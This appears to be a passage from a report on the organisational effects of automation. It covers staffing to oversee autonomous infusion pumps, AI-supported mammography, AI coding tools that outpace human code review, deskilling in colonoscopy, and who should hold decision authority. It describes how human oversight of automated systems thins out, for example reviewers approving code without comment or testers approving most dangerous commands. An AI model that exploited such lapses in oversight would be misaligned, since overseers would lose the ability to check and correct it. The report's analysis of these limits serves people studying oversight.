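With better checking, the hospital could audit decisions that the pumps made alone. The 3,000 reviews in the earlier audit example would take five people 100 hours each. These audits matter more when the team waits for calls, because nobody is watching a pump that gives wrong doses without triggering a call.

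Suppose the hospital uses the whole saving to cut staff, and then finds that the new version gives underweight patients the wrong doses. It decides that operators must approve every dose change for those patients, who use 7 of the 70 pumps. Each of these pumps now needs 2 minutes in every 6, or a third of an operator's time. The other 63 each need 2 minutes in every 42, or 1/21 of an operator's time.

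7 ÷ 3 + 63 ÷ 21 = 5.3 operators working without a pause

With operators busy 70 per cent of the time, the hospital needs eight of them. It could demote the pumps the same day if it had kept all ten operators, but not if it had only five, even if none of them took a break. With five, it would have a strong reason to leave the pumps at a level of autonomy that the evidence no longer supported, even if its rules required demotion.

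If all 70 pumps needed approval for every dose change, the hospital would need 35 operators. No hospital would keep that many people on standby for such a day. The hospital could instead rely on bedside nurses, on-call staff, or help from another hospital, if the people filling in had recent practice and were not already fully occupied.

A company could also reduce the demand on its operators. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they become overloaded, can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. An intensive care unit needs a larger reserve of staff than a taxi company because it cannot send its patients home, whereas a taxi company can stop accepting passengers, as Waymo did in the blackout.

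Estimates of the saving may also leave out new work. Cummings warned at the 2018 workshop that businesses were not considering the future need to maintain robots. During the blackout, Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, which a taxi company with drivers would not have needed to do. The hospital in the pump example could cut at most two of its ten posts, not five, if it wanted to be able to demote the pumps for underweight patients without outside help.

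## Effects on an organisation's output, safety and skills

The time automation saves on one task may not lead to more finished work. A hospital that reads scans twice as fast will treat no more patients if its surgeons are already fully booked. It may also read the scans less accurately, or pay more for the software than it saves in wages. An organisation therefore has to measure task speed, final output, quality and cost separately.

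### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the examinations that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's main result.

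The software gave each woman's examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The largest possible cut was half, since every examination still needed at least one reading. A 44 per cent cut means about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so radiologists gave about one examination in eight a second reading.

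| Measure | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. As the trial's main test of safety, Gommers and colleagues wanted to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI support. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial ruled out an increase of that size. The difference was only about 11 women (roughly 82 with AI support and 93 without), too few to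 establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later as interval cancers. The remaining 1.2 could be cancers that a later screening would have found, or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but women with the second kind are treated needlessly. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European position paper cites as a sign of real benefit. The next screening round would be a better test, because it should find fewer cancers if the software caught them early.

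The trial has not established the cost of AI support either. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2 per cent of the women whose mammograms they read with AI support and 2.0 per cent of the others. Further tests and treatment cost money, as does the software. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that cost-effectiveness and later screening rounds still need study.

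The results also come from version 1.7 of the software. When researchers tested both versions on stored mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45 per cent. The update would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, but it would probably do little to help find the ones that screening misses. A screening programme would still need to check how radiologists work with the new version.

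### Doubling output at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, gave its engineers twelve months to double their output using AI coding tools. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have been submitted for review and added to the main code.

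He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and rose further as they kept using it. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

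The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The larger change was in how the company checked the code.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
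| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed about the same. But the total number of pull requests grew, so there were more faults, and reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. Reverts also don't measure slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. At a merge rate of 85 per cent, each developer produced about 6.6 unmerged pull requests a month, up from 1.9, and some had taken up a reviewer's time.

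Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. The amount is still small compared with a developer's salary, but it excludes other tools and the time people spent on reviews.

This company had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat its gain as an upper bound on what others should expect. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant. Review was also thin in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI had received no outside review or comment.

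### How a fixed stage limits the gain

Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and its reviewers can review 50. If AI doubles the number written to 80, the reviewers still get through only 50, so output rises by 25 per cent and the queue grows by 30 changes a week. The team can hire reviewers, review each change less thoroughly, or let software do some of the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues describe did all three, but relied mostly on software.

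*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains at each stage. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

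| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30 per cent. He and colleagues' company measured its success at the pull-request stage, so its releases may have grown much less than its pull requests. GitHub's public projects are too different from a private company to predict how much less.

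Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more work, such as reviewing. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the other work stays the same, then

growth in output = [θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the previous one. A 1 per cent increase in the previous stage's output raises this stage's output by θ per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human work. If σ is close to zero, more code can hardly make up for the shortage, as in the example of the overloaded reviewers.

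Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by about 21 per cent, and 2.8 times as much code raises it by 24 per cent. No amount of code could raise it by more than 26 per cent. Doubling both the code and the human work would double output, so a company that has already sped up its coding may gain more from improving the next stage.

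The estimate of σ comes from the same shrinking gains that the model is meant to explain, so it does not prove that human review caused them. The gains may also have shrunk because some of the extra code was less useful. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the apps were poor or users had yet to discover them. Their data also exclude most software that companies write for internal use.

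### Skills after a period with AI

Staff who work with AI every day may become worse at working without it, which would matter whenever the system failed or the organisation lowered its level of automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors used it for some examinations but not others. A study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after it. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

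The main objection is that something other than the doctors' skill may have caused the decline in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed in several ways and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. She adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected purely by chance. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection rather than lowered it.

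Other results weaken the case that doctors lost skill. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, according to ICT Health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*. That is below the rate before the software was introduced, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the software may have made up for only part of a real decline. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so a decline within three months looks more like a change in habits than a loss of knowledge. Zhou cites an experiment in which viewers moved their eyes less when such software was on, which is one way doctors' habits could change.

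In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in a total of 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
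| 7 with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it is limited. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

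The two studies also examined different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, as they would if the software broke down for a day. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may impair unassisted work only while doctors are still using it regularly. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors' growing experience makes that result harder to interpret too.

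Even a real loss of skill would not always outweigh the benefit of the software. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Suppose a hospital gains those 8 percentage points when AI is on and loses the Polish study's 6 when it is off. It would still find adenomas in more examinations than before it had AI, provided it used AI in more than about 43 per cent of them. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may already have become worse through exposure to AI, which would exaggerate the 8-point gain. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

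### An endoscopy unit that went back to unaided work

Some organisations reverse automation when it does not help. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried AI software for colonoscopy for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of examinations with it and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The unit stopped using the software, though it is still discussing whether to use it.

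This reversal was easy because the software only marked possible growths and the doctors had kept examining every patient themselves, so the unit did not have to rehire anyone or rebuild skills. A hospital that had halved its team of pump operators would have to recruit and train replacements before it could reverse the change.

A trial period is therefore the best time to reverse the change, provided that the organisation keeps its staff until the results are known. The trial also needs a comparison like Stanford's. If the unit had looked only at examinations with the software, it might have considered a detection rate of 40 per cent a success.

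### Savings that arrive before losses

Savings from automation usually appear sooner than the harm it may cause. The MASAI radiologists had less to read from the start, but the researchers had to wait two years after screening to count interval cancers, and published that result in January 2026. The software company could count merged pull requests every month, but its target did not measure how much code people had stopped reviewing.

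Suppose an intensive care unit saves 10,000 a month by cutting two pump operators, and the cut causes, on average, one additional serious accident every five years, costing 1 million. The cut saves 120,000 a year but loses an average of 200,000, so it is a mistake. Even so, there is about an 82 per cent chance of no additional accident in any one year, and a 55 per cent chance of none in three years. A manager who changes jobs after three years would probably leave with a record of savings and no additional accidents.

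The decision is even more tempting if someone else pays for the accidents. If the unit's budget covers only a tenth of the loss, the unit appears to gain 100,000 a year from the cut, although the hospital as a whole loses 80,000. Patients also suffer harm that appears in neither budget. Similarly, when Waymo's staff were overloaded during the San Francisco blackout, some of the harm fell on the city's emergency services and the people waiting for them.

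The hospital could correct this by charging the unit 200,000 a year for the additional risk, much as an insurer charges a premium. The manager would then see the expected loss each month, whether or not an accident had happened. The charge is hard to set because there are too few accidents to estimate their rate from past records. Random audits and near misses provide more frequent evidence, and the hospital should recalculate the charge when the supplier retrains the software or the unit changes its staffing.

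### Who should hold the authority to decide

An organisation may do better to give an employee the final say even when an AI's choices would match its goals more closely. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this choice. The organisation may need the employee to spend effort finding out which option is best, and the employee has less reason to do so if the findings will not affect the decision. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this risk to people falling asleep at the wheel.

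For example, suppose a doctor can examine a patient closely before a treatment decision. The examination takes 3 units of effort, and what she learns is worth 10 units to her if she makes the decision. When she has the final say, she examines the patient. If the software decides and passes only 20 per cent of cases to her, without telling her in advance which ones, the examination is worth an average of 2 units, which is less than the effort, so she skips it. If it passes 40 per cent to her, the examination is worth an average of 4 units, so she does it.

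In the model, an organisation that needs the employee's effort is more likely to leave the decision to the employee and spend less on making the AI reliable. It may even adopt a biased AI. One possible reason is that a doctor who disagrees with the software's usual choice has more to gain from checking the patient herself.

Part of this fits the 1993 experiments in which people monitored automation more closely when its reliability varied. But it would be dangerous for the hospital to pass more cases to the doctor by making the software fail more often, because patients would certainly face more errors and the doctor might not try harder. The hospital could instead pass a random share of cases to her, or reward her for catching errors in audits. Athey concludes more broadly that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

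Authority also does little good if people do not use it. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command but approved 86 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the software company's reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. In the model, authority encourages effort, but a reviewer with too many cases may not have time to make any. The model also assumes that whoever assigns the authority cares about the outcome of the decisions. An intensive care manager who gains from lower staffing but does not pay for accidents might let the pump decide even when a doctor's examination would prevent serious harm.

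If a bedside examination reveals something that the software's data leave out, such as confusion or pain, a doctor should decide the pump's dose and have enough time to examine the patient. Requiring a doctor's decision would take effort without improving the dose if the examination adds nothing and the software has a good record on similar patients.
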